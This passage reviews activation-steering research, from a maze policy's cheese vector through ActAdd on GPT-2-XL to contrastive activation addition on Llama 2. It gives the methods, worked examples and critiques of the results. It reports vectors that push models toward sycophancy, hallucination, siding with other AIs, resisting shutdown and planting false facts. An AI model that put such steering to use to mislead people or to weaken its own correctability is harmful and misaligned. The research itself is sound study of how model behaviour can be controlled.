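Turner replied that changing where the mouse perceives the cheese to be is one way to change its cheese-seeking motivation. He defined this motivation as the part of the forward pass that attracts the mouse to a nearby target, which follows the cheese if there is any. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation. Someone who inspects one of these operations will naturally ask where the motivation is.

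The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simpler things and that editing a belief can redirect the mouse, but doubted that this would scale to agents that make complicated plans. The commenter argued that changing one of such an agent's beliefs doesn't reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as putting red balls in a blue basket, but that editing its values might, if it has a part that holds them. Turner agreed that redirecting a very advanced system in this way was probably impractical. He said he was more interested in how training shapes motivation and in new steering techniques the work might produce.

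The two positions are largely compatible under Turner's definition, because channel 55 carries a location and the motivation uses it. But the definition also makes "goal representation" a modest claim about the channel itself. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would need the cheese's location just as much and could have an identical channel 55. Raising an activation there would then drive the mouse away. The location becomes a destination through the way later layers use it, and even an activation of +5.5 sometimes fails to attract the mouse.

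*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, compares activations in those later layers across two mazes that differ by a single wall. The path to the cheese leads up in the first maze and right in the second. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Other channels in that layer appear to correspond to right, down or left. The network seems to have turned locations into directions by this stage.

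When the cheese was in the training region, a high sum in channel 121 almost always meant that the cheese lay upwards. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of the decision-square cases with a high sum, usually away from the cheese. The author then tested 1,000 15×15 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent.

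This edit comes after the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, so it changes the mouse's choices without changing the cheese location those channels carry. This suggests that the signal for the cheese's location and the link from that signal to the mouse's choices are at least partly separate in this network. The cheese vector acts at the earlier stage. It transfers narrowly, and its effect closely matches that of removing the cheese, which favours the view that it carries the sight of the cheese. It could still be affecting a local link, because damping the mouse's response to a signal at one place would produce much the same behaviour.

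### Experiments that would separate the readings

To test whether the vector carries a goal or the sight of the cheese, an experimenter could add a second piece of cheese far from the first and subtract a vector computed for only one of them. If the subtraction weakens a general goal of reaching cheese, both pieces should attract the mouse less. If it only hides that one piece from the network, the other should attract the mouse as much as before. A maze with two pieces would be unfamiliar to the network, so the experimenter would first have to check that the unmodified network steers the mouse to either piece.

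It is harder to tell whether the vector affects the sight of the cheese or a local link between seeing the cheese and moving toward it. One could subtract the vector and then train a simple classifier to recover the cheese's position from the activations just after the edit. If the classifier could still recover the position easily while the mouse ignored the cheese, the vector would be acting on the link. If the position were no longer recoverable, the vector would have removed the signal. Because the classifier might pick up traces that the network itself never uses, evidence for the link would need a further check that restoring it makes the mouse pursue the cheese again.

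Resolving the dispute over belief and motivation calls for a different agent, because the maze network was only ever rewarded for reaching the cheese. Suppose an agent learned to approach cheese in mazes with grey walls and avoid it in mazes with green walls. If an activation encodes only where the cheese is, raising it at a chosen square should attract the agent to that square in grey mazes and repel it in green ones. If the activation encodes a destination, the agent should go to the square in both. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* comes closer to this test by using Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent has to collect up to three keys before it reaches a gem.

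## Activation addition in GPT-2-XL

A contrast pair for a language model can be two short pieces of text, such as "Love" and "Hate", instead of the two maze pictures used for the mouse. Turner and several colleagues, including Mini and Thiergart, tried this in early 2023, prompted by Turner's conjecture that simple arithmetic on activations can change a model's values. They first called the method algebraic value editing, but renamed it activation addition, or ActAdd, because they found the first name too laden with theory.

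In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights and was then four years old. It was the third language model they tried. They explain that the smaller GPT-2 models wrote so poorly that it was hard to tell whether a vector or the model had failed.

### The algorithm

The method needs a prompt from the user, a pair of steering prompts, a layer ℓ and a coefficient c.

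1. Choose two steering prompts, p₊ for the property the text should have and p₋ for its opposite. If there is no obvious opposite, p₋ can be blank spaces.
2. Split both into tokens and add spaces to the end of the shorter one until they have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model once on each and record the residual stream at every position just before layer ℓ.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position, and multiply the result by c.
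5. Start a forward pass on the user's prompt. Just before layer ℓ, add the result to the residual streams at the first positions, then let the pass continue.

For each position i that the steering prompts cover, the new residual stream is

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + c·(h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ)

and the other positions keep their values at that layer. The "vector" is therefore a short row of vectors, one per position. As the model writes, its new tokens join the end of the text while the addition stays at the front, and attention carries the effect forward.

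Turner and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient by trial, usually searching layers 6 to 24 and coefficients 3 to 20. They found that settings that worked for one pair often worked for similar ones. More abstract properties seemed to need later layers. The "Love" vector worked best at layer 6, and a vector for conspiracy theories worked best at layer 23.

### "Love" minus "Hate", position by position

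In the best-known example, the user's prompt is "I hate you because", the layer is 6 and the coefficient is 5. GPT-2's tokenizer treats "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs one space of padding to match. Every text also begins with a special marker at position 0.

| Position | User's prompt | p₊ | p₋ | Added before layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | opening marker | opening marker | opening marker | Nothing, since the two are identical |
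| 1 | I | Love | H | 5 × (Love − H) |
| 2 | hate | space | ate | 5 × (space − ate) |
| 3 | you | | | Nothing |
| 4 | because | | | Nothing |

The words in the last column stand for residual streams just before layer 6, which by then contain more than the tokens themselves. Through attention, the stream at the space can contain information about "Love", and the stream at "ate" can contain information about the "H" before it. The opening marker has nothing before it to attend to, so its stream is the same in every prompt and the subtraction cancels it.

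From layer 6 onwards, "you" and "because" attend to the two altered positions. The model predicts its first new word from the residual stream at "because", which the addition does not directly change. The continuation began "you're a coward" without steering and "you're a wonderful person" with it.

Part of the addition lands on the word "hate", so some of the change in tone might come from obscuring "hate" rather than from adding love. The researchers found that a different vector, "Anger" minus "Calm", was about as large before multiplication as the residual stream at the same position. If the "Love" vector is similar in size, a coefficient of 5 would outweigh most of what the stream at "hate" contained. The word doesn't disappear entirely, since "you" and "because" have already had six layers in which to pick up information from it. Adding a random vector of the same size at the same positions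 would help separate the two effects. The researchers ran that control for the anger vector, and the random vector did not make the text angry, but they published no equivalent for this example.

### Why a pair and not a single prompt

Turner and colleagues found that adding the activations for "Love" alone worked less well. In their example, the continuation of "I hate you because" began "you're a jerk" and became more hostile.

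A plausible reason is that the activations for any prompt contain much that is unrelated to its meaning. Suppose the stream for "Love" is m + a, where m is what any short prompt would give at that position and a is particular to "Love". Adding five times this stream also adds 5m, which may push the activations far from anything useful. If the stream for "Hate" is m + b, the difference is a − b and m cancels. This would also explain why subtracting a blank space helped, since the stream for a space contains m but no opposite meaning.

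The evidence that a pair of prompts works better than a single prompt is weak, though. A commenter compared text generated with 5 × "Love" and with 5 × ("Love" − "Hate") without knowing which was which. The commenter judged the single prompt's text more loving 15 times and the pair's 12 times, and judged each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that his evidence came from early tests with other prompts, and that he had no experiment to cite.

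### Demonstrations and how the researchers selected them

The other demonstrations covered tone, topic and facts:

| Steering prompts | Layer | Coefficient | User's prompt | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intent to praise" − "Intent to hurt" | 6 | 15 | "I want to kill you because you're such a" | "great actor" |
| "Bush did 9/11 because" − spaces | 23 | 1 | "Barack Obama was born in" | "a secret CIA prison" |
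| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20 | 10 | "I think you're" | A string of insults |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − the same sentence with "France" | 24 | 10 | "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" | "the Vatican" |

For each vector, the researchers generated three continuations with steering and three without, and used the pair they found most compelling as the example. They picked the "Love" example that opened their first account from thirty, because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity. They said three would have been enough if they had allowed it.

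Picking the best of several continuations can make an unreliable method look reliable. If a vector produces a convincing continuation 30 per cent of the time, at least one of three will be convincing about 66 per cent of the time. With thirty tries, even a 10 per cent success rate produces at least one about 96 per cent of the time. In the Eiffel Tower vector's other two continuations, the crowds went to Florence and to the French Quarter of New Orleans, so the vector was more reliable at moving the tower out of Paris than at moving it to Rome.

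The researchers disclosed all this. They fixed the sampling settings (which control how randomly the program picks each token) before they began, and later repeated the demonstrations with other random seeds. They also asked Peli Grietzer, who didn't know their settings, to find good ones for the unmodified model, and the demonstrations worked at his settings too. These checks address luck in the sampling but not the choice of vectors. The researchers tried various prompt pairs and kept the ones that worked. They also left out one of the twelve vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability, because its first three continuations were unimpressive.

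### Failures

The researchers spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and did not find one. Their published attempt was "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. The steered text stayed in English and included the words "the 'appelle' is a mare". The vector seems to have carried pieces of the French phrase but not the information that it was French.

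A commenter soon got further with the smaller GPT-2 by adding together 56 activation differences, taken from sentences that start in English and switch to French. The output looked like French but made little sense. The unmodified model did no better when it continued a French text, so part of the problem was the model's weak French. Turner tried the commenter's vectors in GPT-2-XL and found that they still worked at about 0.8 of their strength but not at 0.5. He pointed out that such a large addition probably overwrites most of what the affected positions contain.

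Conditional instructions failed as well. The researchers made one vector from a promise to follow the word "goose" with a special scream. After "geese", the steered model produced garbled text about dying instead of the scream. Steering could make the model mention some of a prompt's content, but the researchers could not use it to give the model a rule to follow.

Small changes in wording also affected how well steering worked, for reasons nobody could explain. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, even though the two vectors were similar in size. Several slight variations on the Eiffel Tower prompts worked much worse.

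The researchers also couldn't predict when a coefficient would be too large. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 ruined the model's grammar, whereas the anger vector gave readable text at 2,000. Mini explained part of this by pointing out that each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so beyond a certain point a larger coefficient makes almost no further difference. This explains why 2,000 was no worse than, say, 200 for the anger vector, but not why the wedding vector ruined the grammar at 100.

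Choosing where to add the vector involved a similar trade-off. Turner and colleagues added a "wedding" vector at the front, middle or end of a prompt and counted wedding-related words in 100 continuations for each position. The average count per continuation rose from 0.70 at the front to 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end, but with the vector at the end, the text often became incoherent where the prompt stopped. They suggest that the model has no chance to integrate a change at the last position through attention. They used the front position in their main experiments.

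### The "weddings" test

Samples of text can't show whether a vector damages a model in ways that nobody happens to notice. The researchers therefore measured how well GPT-2-XL predicts ordinary text with and without a vector, using a quantity called perplexity. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a text, its perplexity on that text is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n)

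A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower perplexity means better predictions. The researchers divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's, so a ratio below 1 means that steering made the text easier to predict.

GPT-4 wrote one summary of trends in the wedding industry and another of trends in shipping, and both were split into sentences for testing. The steering vector was the activations for "weddings" minus those for a space, with a coefficient of 1. A useful vector should lower perplexity on the wedding sentences without changing it on the shipping sentences.

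The vector's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was added. Before layer 9, it clearly raised perplexity on the shipping sentences. Between layers 10 and 17, it lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the others. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to degrade the model, and the researchers concede that some of their demonstrations used larger coefficients and probably did so too.

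They then compared the vector at layer 16 with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence:

| Text | With the vector | With the word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Shipping sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On average, the vector made each correct token in the wedding sentences about 14 per cent more probable, and the word in the prompt had nearly the same effect. On the shipping sentences, the vector made almost no difference, while the word in the prompt made each correct token about 12 per cent less probable.

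### Does the method just insert a token?

The comparison was meant to test whether adding the "weddings" vector simply has the same effect as inserting the word "weddings" into the text. If it does, the two columns should be about the same. They are close for the wedding sentences but not for the shipping sentences, so at layer 16 the vector is not equivalent to an extra word at the start.

Turner and colleagues also used the anger vector to test whether steering only inserts tokens. If it did, the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", the vectors with which their residual streams start, should be enough to steer the model. The researchers added this difference at layer 20, but the text became little or no angrier. Taking the difference just before layer 2 instead made some continuations angry and others friendly. Even after they enlarged that difference to match the size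 of the usual vector, recorded at layer 20, it worked less well. The intervening layers evidently add something that matters for the vector's effect.

Other results fit the token explanation better. When the researchers added a wedding vector at the last position of "I went up to my friend and said", the most probable next tokens included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". These make no sense after "said", but a commenter noticed that they all follow naturally after "wedding". The model behaved much as if that word were in the last position. A vector added before layer 9 also disrupts unrelated text, as the word does when it is in the prompt. Early additions may therefore resemble inserted words more closely than later ones do, though the researchers directly compared the vector with the word only at layer 16.

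The figures are a poor guide to whether steering is better than prompting. The prompt was just the word "weddings" placed in front of an unrelated sentence. The result is ungrammatical, which by itself could make the sentence harder to predict. The researchers acknowledge that a competent prompt would be more like an instruction to talk about weddings a lot. They had also compared many layers and several coefficients on these same sentences, but they tried only one prompt. A crude prompt is good enough for their stated purpose, which was to find out whether the two interventions work in the same way. But the results support their further conclusion, that activation addition was slightly more effective than prompting and much less disruptive, only for this particular prompt.

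### Larger tests of the wedding vector

The August 2023 preprint repeated the perplexity test on 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Half of them contained at least one of nine wedding-related words. The more such words a document had, the more the vector improved the model's predictions, and predictions for unrelated documents stayed about the same. (The formula in the preprint has a minus sign in the wrong place and would make every perplexity ratio negative.)

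In a sample of 500 documents, most of the tokens that gained the most probability were related to weddings. "Bride" became about five times as probable on average. The seemingly unrelated tokens "OG" and "08" also roughly doubled in probability. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the model stores these tokens in directions that overlap with those for weddings.

To test topic steering, the researchers had GPT-2-XL continue "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times at each layer, generating 40 tokens each time. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the steered continuations contained a wedding-related word, against about 2 per cent without steering. The effect is large, but it comes from one topic and one prompt, and the researchers had originally picked that prompt because it gives the model an opening to mention weddings. A continuation also counts if it merely repeats the word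 in the steering prompt.

The success rate was highest at layer 6, where the same vector had raised perplexity on the shipping sentences. The best perplexity results came from different settings, so a user may have to give up some performance on one measure to improve the other.

To check whether the model lost knowledge when steered, Turner and colleagues used ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences, each with a missing word for the model to supply. For example, the model has to supply "water" as the thing a salad spinner is used to remove. The wedding vector hardly changed how often the right word was among the model's top guesses. Each answer was a single token, so the test would not detect damage to longer reasoning. They note that GPT-2-XL was too weak for them to test reasoning at all.

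### Tests on other models

The 2024 revision added newer models, though all of them are now old and small. The wedding vector behaved much the same in the 6-billion-weight GPT-J as it had in GPT-2-XL. Five of the original demonstrations went less well on the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama. The vectors for anger, the Eiffel Tower and avoiding talk of injuries failed, while the praise vector worked. The "Love" vector also seemed to work, but the unsteered model had already written "I love you" when continuing "I hate you because". Turner and colleagues had kept the layers and coefficients from GPT-2-XL, which may not suit a different model, so poor settings could partly explain the failures.

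The revision also measured toxicity, meaning how abusive the generated text is, and sentiment. Both tests used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, on Meta's OPT with 6.7 billion weights and on LLaMA-3 with 8 billion:

| Model | Toxicity without steering | Toxicity with steering | Gain in positive text on the sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 21 percentage points |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 25 percentage points |

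Activation addition reduced toxicity by about a sixth on OPT and by about 5 per cent on LLaMA-3. Turner and colleagues report both reductions as statistically significant, but the second is small. The gains in sentiment were much larger. In every case, the text also became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt, more so for sentiment than for toxicity. Turner and colleagues argue that some loss of relevance is unavoidable, because a friendly continuation of a hostile prompt is bound to be less relevant to it.

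### How the claims changed

In May 2023, the researchers were enthusiastic about the method but unsure how important it was. They thought it might let people choose which of a model's goals are active, or might only produce "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". They claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors found without optimization. Several commenters objected that the technique resembled earlier work more than this claim suggested, and one asked for a quantitative comparison with methods that change a model's weights.

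The August preprint made firmer claims, describing activation addition as a lightweight way to control text that "preserves overall model performance", though the supporting tests used the wedding vector. It did not measure the method against rivals, and its conclusion qualified the evidence about how models represent things with "at least in GPT-2". Turner and colleagues also listed practical drawbacks. Users still have to search for a good prompt pair, layer and coefficient, and they need access to the model's activations, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

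By 2024, Turner and colleagues were claiming state-of-the-art results on toxicity and sentiment. Unlike the 2023 claims, this one depends on how well other methods perform under the same conditions. They took the figures for some rival methods from other papers, which had used different sampling settings. Those settings can affect toxicity and fluency by themselves, so the ranking is uncertain. Their significance test also compares a sample of their own results with a single fixed number for each rival, which ignores any uncertainty in the rival's score. The paper's comparisons of each model with its unsteered version avoid both problems.

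## Contrastive activation addition and the move to averaged vectors

A vector made from one pair of prompts contains every difference between them. "Love" and "Hate" differ in meaning, but also in number of tokens and in the kinds of text where they tend to occur. Longer prompts can also differ in phrasing or topic. Subtraction alone can't separate these differences from the intended one, which may partly explain why small changes in wording affected activation addition so much.

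Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the differences in activations across many pairs of contrasting prompts. Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, developed the method with Turner and others on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models. Their paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, won an Outstanding Paper Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2024.

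### What averaging removes

For pair i, let pᵢ be the activations for the text that shows a behaviour and nᵢ those for the text that lacks it. With N pairs, the steering vector is the mean difference

v = [(p₁ − n₁) + (p₂ − n₂) + … + (p_N − n_N)] / N

Here are three invented pairs with two activations each:

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) |
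| 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| 3 | (9, 6) | (6, 7) | (3, −1) |
| Mean | (5.33, 3.33) | (3.33, 3.33) | (2, 0) |

Suppose the first number depends on the behaviour and the second on incidental wording. The differences in the second number cancel when averaged, leaving (2, 0). Steering with pair 1 alone would have changed the second number more than the first.

The bottom row also shows that subtracting the two column averages gives the same vector, so it doesn't matter how the texts are paired. Matching helps by making both columns cover the same questions, but it may not be essential, since the topics should roughly balance with enough texts. In a comment on one of Rimsky's posts, Turner cited experiments by Liu and colleagues in which steering still worked with unmatched texts.

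If the unwanted differences are independent and average zero, their mean over N pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so 100 pairs leave about a tenth as much as one. A difference that recurs in every pair doesn't shrink. If the answer that shows the behaviour were always labelled A, the vector would contain the full difference between "A" and "B". Rimsky's recipe in *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* therefore randomizes which letter labels which answer. Even so, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the letter of the desired answer still affects how well steering works on some datasets.

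The Llama 2 experiments all used full sets of pairs, so they don't show how much the averaging contributed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors computed from 15 to 150 pairs with one computed from 500. As the number of pairs grew, the vectors generally became closer in direction to the 500-pair vector, though the rate varied by dataset. Some of that similarity is due to overlapping data, since the smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs.

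*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it measures behaviour. More examples improved steering even though the average difference became smaller. In the invented pairs, the average, (2, 0), is likewise shorter than any of the three differences, because part of their length came from wording and averaging cancels that part. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) finds that how well the differences agree in direction also predicts steering success.

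### Rimsky's sycophancy experiments

Rimsky began in the summer of 2023 by studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. She was in the same mentorship programme that had supported the maze project. Her mentor was Evan Hubinger, who had suggested the original experiment with cheese in the corner.

For *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Rimsky used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 before any chat training. Her pairs of texts came from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. In one pair, a doctoral student says that private firms have too much influence on language research, then asks whether the model agrees. The two texts are identical except that one ends with the letter for "agree" and the other with the letter for "disagree". Rimsky took the difference between the activations at the last token of each pair, at layer 29 of 32,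 and averaged it over 5,000 pairs.

She then tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's score fell when she added the vector and rose when she subtracted it. Asked where fortune cookies originated, the model with the vector added answered "of course, China", while the model with it subtracted said that nobody knows for sure.

Rimsky inferred that agreeing with a user's opinions and repeating popular falsehoods partly share a cause. This is possible, but the TruthfulQA questions she shows contain no user opinion. Several of the answers generated with the vector added also use "of course", so the vector may have carried confidence or conventional wisdom as well as sycophancy.

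In August she moved to Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained further with human ratings of its answers. In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, she added the vector at each new token the model generated. The steered output described dessert for every meal as a great idea. Steering at one layer also produced the claim that 2 + 2 = 5 was "an absolute truth".

When commenters asked how the unsteered model compared, Rimsky ran another test and found that subtracting the vector had much less effect than adding it. The maze vectors had also worked mainly in one direction. The chat model may have had little sycophancy to remove on those questions.

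Turner gives his account of the method's history in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Rimsky, 2024), a forum post he wrote that appeared under Rimsky's name on January 2. He traces the work from the cheese vector through GPT-2-XL to Llama 2, and calls the GPT-2-XL vectors relatively crude, partly because they were not averaged over prompts. He credits Rimsky with the idea of using a dataset of contrast pairs and himself with the original idea of activation addition. The paper notes that other groups also used or tested the mean difference in 2023.

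### The procedure on Llama 2 Chat

CAA differs from activation addition in where the experimenter reads and adds the activations, as well as in the number of pairs:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite.
2. Make two copies of each question. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter.
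3. Run the model on both and record the residual stream at the answer letter, at one layer.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first and average over all questions. Rescale the results so that the vectors for different behaviours have the same length.
5. When a user asks something, add c·v at every position after the user's prompt. A positive c should strengthen the behaviour and a negative c should weaken it.

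In one question, a developer asks for the model's consent to make it use more slang. The two copies of the question are identical up to the final "A" or "B", so length and topic cancel when their activations are subtracted. The letter means little by itself, but attention lets the model combine it with the answer it stands for. Turner's reason for reading the activations at the letter is that the model should be about to explain its choice. When Rimsky and colleagues let the model continue from that point, it typically justified whichever answer they had given it.

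They also plotted the activations in two dimensions to see whether the two kinds of answer formed separate groups. The activations always grouped by answer letter, but they began to group by behaviour only about a third of the way through the network. For refusal, this happened suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

To choose a layer, they tried all of them with coefficients of 1 and −1. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-weight model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-weight model. Rimsky's first experiment had used a much later layer, 29. The comparison between layers isn't quite even, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer and they did not tune the coefficient for each. A vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

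### Effects on seven behaviours

Most of the questions came from Anthropic's datasets, but GPT-4 generated those for hallucination and refusal. Rimsky and colleagues kept 50 questions per behaviour for testing. In the multiple-choice test, they measured the probability the model gave to the answer letter that matched the behaviour. In the open-ended test, the model wrote its own answer, and GPT-4 rated how strongly it showed the behaviour from 0 to 10.

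These are the results for the 7-billion-weight chat model, steered at layer 13. Each cell gives the score with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added:

| Behaviour | Pairs | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 360 | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 290 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
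| Hallucination (making things up) | 1,000 | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 950 | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown | 903 | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The paper's name for accepting shutdown is "Survival Instinct", but a high score means that the model is willing to be turned off.

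The vectors for corrigibility, hallucination and accepting shutdown worked in both directions on both the multiple-choice and open-ended tests. The open-ended results matter more for practical use. Because those questions had no lettered options, the results also show that the vectors contain more than a preference for a letter.

In the multiple-choice test, both adding and subtracting the vector for sycophancy, the behaviour that started the project, lowered the score. The larger model showed the same pattern. Turner's post had reported that adding a sycophancy vector generally made the sycophantic letter more likely in both models, so the result may depend on the questions.

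Refusal hardly changed in the open-ended test, despite a clear effect on the multiple-choice answers. The rating for siding with other AIs rose slightly even when the researchers subtracted the vector, though it stayed below 1 throughout. The paper's claim that CAA changed all seven behaviours in the intended direction is therefore too strong for these coefficients. The researchers couldn't use much larger coefficients without lowering the quality of the text.

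### Comparisons with system prompts and finetuning

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Rimsky and colleagues wrote one to encourage each behaviour and one to discourage it, and measured their effect on the larger model's multiple-choice answers. Adding the vector to the encouraging prompt raised the score for five of the seven behaviours, for example from 0.79 to 0.93 for corrigibility. It lowered the score for the other two, sycophancy and refusal. The vector alone scored higher than the encouraging prompt on four behaviours.

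Some of these prompts were weak baselines. Telling the model that it hallucinates a lot was meant to raise the hallucination score, but the score fell from 0.54 to 0.52. The researchers accept that better prompts might have done more, but argue that CAA is more reliable because it needs no search for a prompt. However, CAA does need hundreds of suitable questions and a search for a layer.

To compare CAA with finetuning, the researchers trained the smaller model on the same questions to choose the letter that matched the behaviour. In the open-ended test, finetuning increased five of the seven behaviours more than adding the vector did. CAA did better on the other two, the preference for immediate reward and sycophancy. Combining the two methods extended the effect of finetuning in both directions for three behaviours.

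The model finetuned to be sycophantic picked the sycophantic letter on only 44 per cent of the test questions, so it had not learned the multiple-choice task. Its open-ended score of 0 is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that, for sycophancy, finetuning on multiple-choice questions fails to carry over to open-ended answers.

Turner reports a separate comparison, in which the finetuned models chose the intended letter more than 95 per cent of the time. Another language model, Claude 2, judged the open-ended answers:

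| Model | Sycophantic answers without the vector | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 22% |
| Finetuned to be sycophantic | 12.5% | 32.5% |

Turner attributes the vector's advantage over finetuning to how each method uses a question. Once finetuning has made the model almost certain to choose A, further training on that question changes the model little. CAA runs the model on both answers and compares the resulting activations, which can reveal differences beyond the choice of letter. He also warns that the combined effect is a single data point.

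A commenter on Rimsky's August post objected that finetuning on answer letters and then testing on free text is unnatural. The commenter added that the results did not show steering to be better than finetuning at removing sycophancy, which is what a developer would usually want. Subtracting the vector reduced the sycophancy rate to 1 per cent and finetuning against sycophancy reduced it to 2 per cent, a difference too small to separate the two methods.

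Making a CAA vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while finetuning took ten minutes on two.

### The cost to general ability

To check whether steering harmed the larger model's performance, Rimsky and colleagues measured the probability it gave to the correct answer on 570 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. That probability was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors. Subtracting a vector usually did more harm than adding it, except with the refusal vector.

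"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" concludes that steering did not significantly affect performance on MMLU. However, each question had been reduced to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered model scored only 0.13 above that, and subtracting the hallucination vector removed almost half of the margin. The wedding vector had done less damage to GPT-2-XL's predictions on unrelated text, but the two tests measure different things.

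Subtracting the sycophancy vector made the chat models only slightly more truthful. It raised the larger model's average on TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.62, while adding the vector lowered the average to 0.57. Steering a model to agree less can also make it reject true statements. *Playing Devil's Advocate* finds that CAA, unlike some vectors for sceptical personas, does not preserve accuracy when the user is right.

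### Mean-centring

CAA requires an opposite for each example, and some properties don't have an obvious one. It isn't clear what the opposite of a fantasy story would be. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, start from texts that share a property and write the activations for each as

xᵢ = αᵢ·f + b + uᵢ

Here f is the direction for the property, αᵢ is its strength in that text, b is an offset common to all the model's activations, and uᵢ is the part specific to that text. Averaging over many texts nearly cancels the uᵢ terms but leaves b, which is large in language models. Mean-centring removes b by subtracting the average activations for a sample of ordinary training text. In CAA, b cancels within each pair, as it does in "Love" minus "Hate".

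*Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) points out that subtracting a matched opposite removes the opposite concept along with b. Suppose b is (10, 10), love adds (2, 0) and hate adds (0, 3), so the activations are (12, 10) for "love" and (10, 13) for "hate". Mean-centring gives (12, 10) − (10, 10) = (2, 0), which is love alone. Subtracting the opposite gives (12, 10) − (10, 13) = (2, −3), which is more love and less hate. The two methods give the same direction only if love and hate point in opposite directions.

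A matched comparison can also remove features that mean-centring leaves in. The average activation for sports stories reflects both storytelling and sport. Subtracting the average for ordinary text keeps both, while subtracting the average for stories of many genres leaves mainly sport. CAA's pairs similarly remove the multiple-choice format, which both sides share.

Jorgensen and colleagues show the effect of the offset by listing the words that each vector most promotes in GPT-2-XL. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all promoted the same words, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and the science fiction vector promoted "interstellar".

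Centring was also tested in GPT-J on vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. It raised average accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent, mostly through large gains on two tasks, but it did not help at every layer. In a test on toxic comments with GPT-2 Small, a centred vector made from many loving texts beat both its uncentred version and the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Only the comparison with the uncentred version isolates the effect of centring, because the "Love" minus "Hate" vector was also made from different data, a single pair.

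Plain mean differences remain in use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses CAA because it is simple and well supported. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead centres by subtracting an average over several concepts, and filters out directions that vary for unrelated reasons. Filtering improved CAA's vectors more than the centred ones, but vectors that were both centred and filtered scored highest on all three models tested.

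## The conjecture that activation arithmetic can change a model's values

The March 2023 post on the cheese vector also contained a much broader claim, which Turner named the algebraic value-editing conjecture. The conjecture is that one can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties, without retraining the model", using techniques about as simple as the one that worked on the mouse. Alignment-relevant properties are those that affect whether a system does what people want, such as honesty or a tendency to deceive.

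Turner's example was a "niceness vector", the activations for prompts that lead to nice completions minus those for prompts that lead to unkind ones.

### A weak form and a strong form

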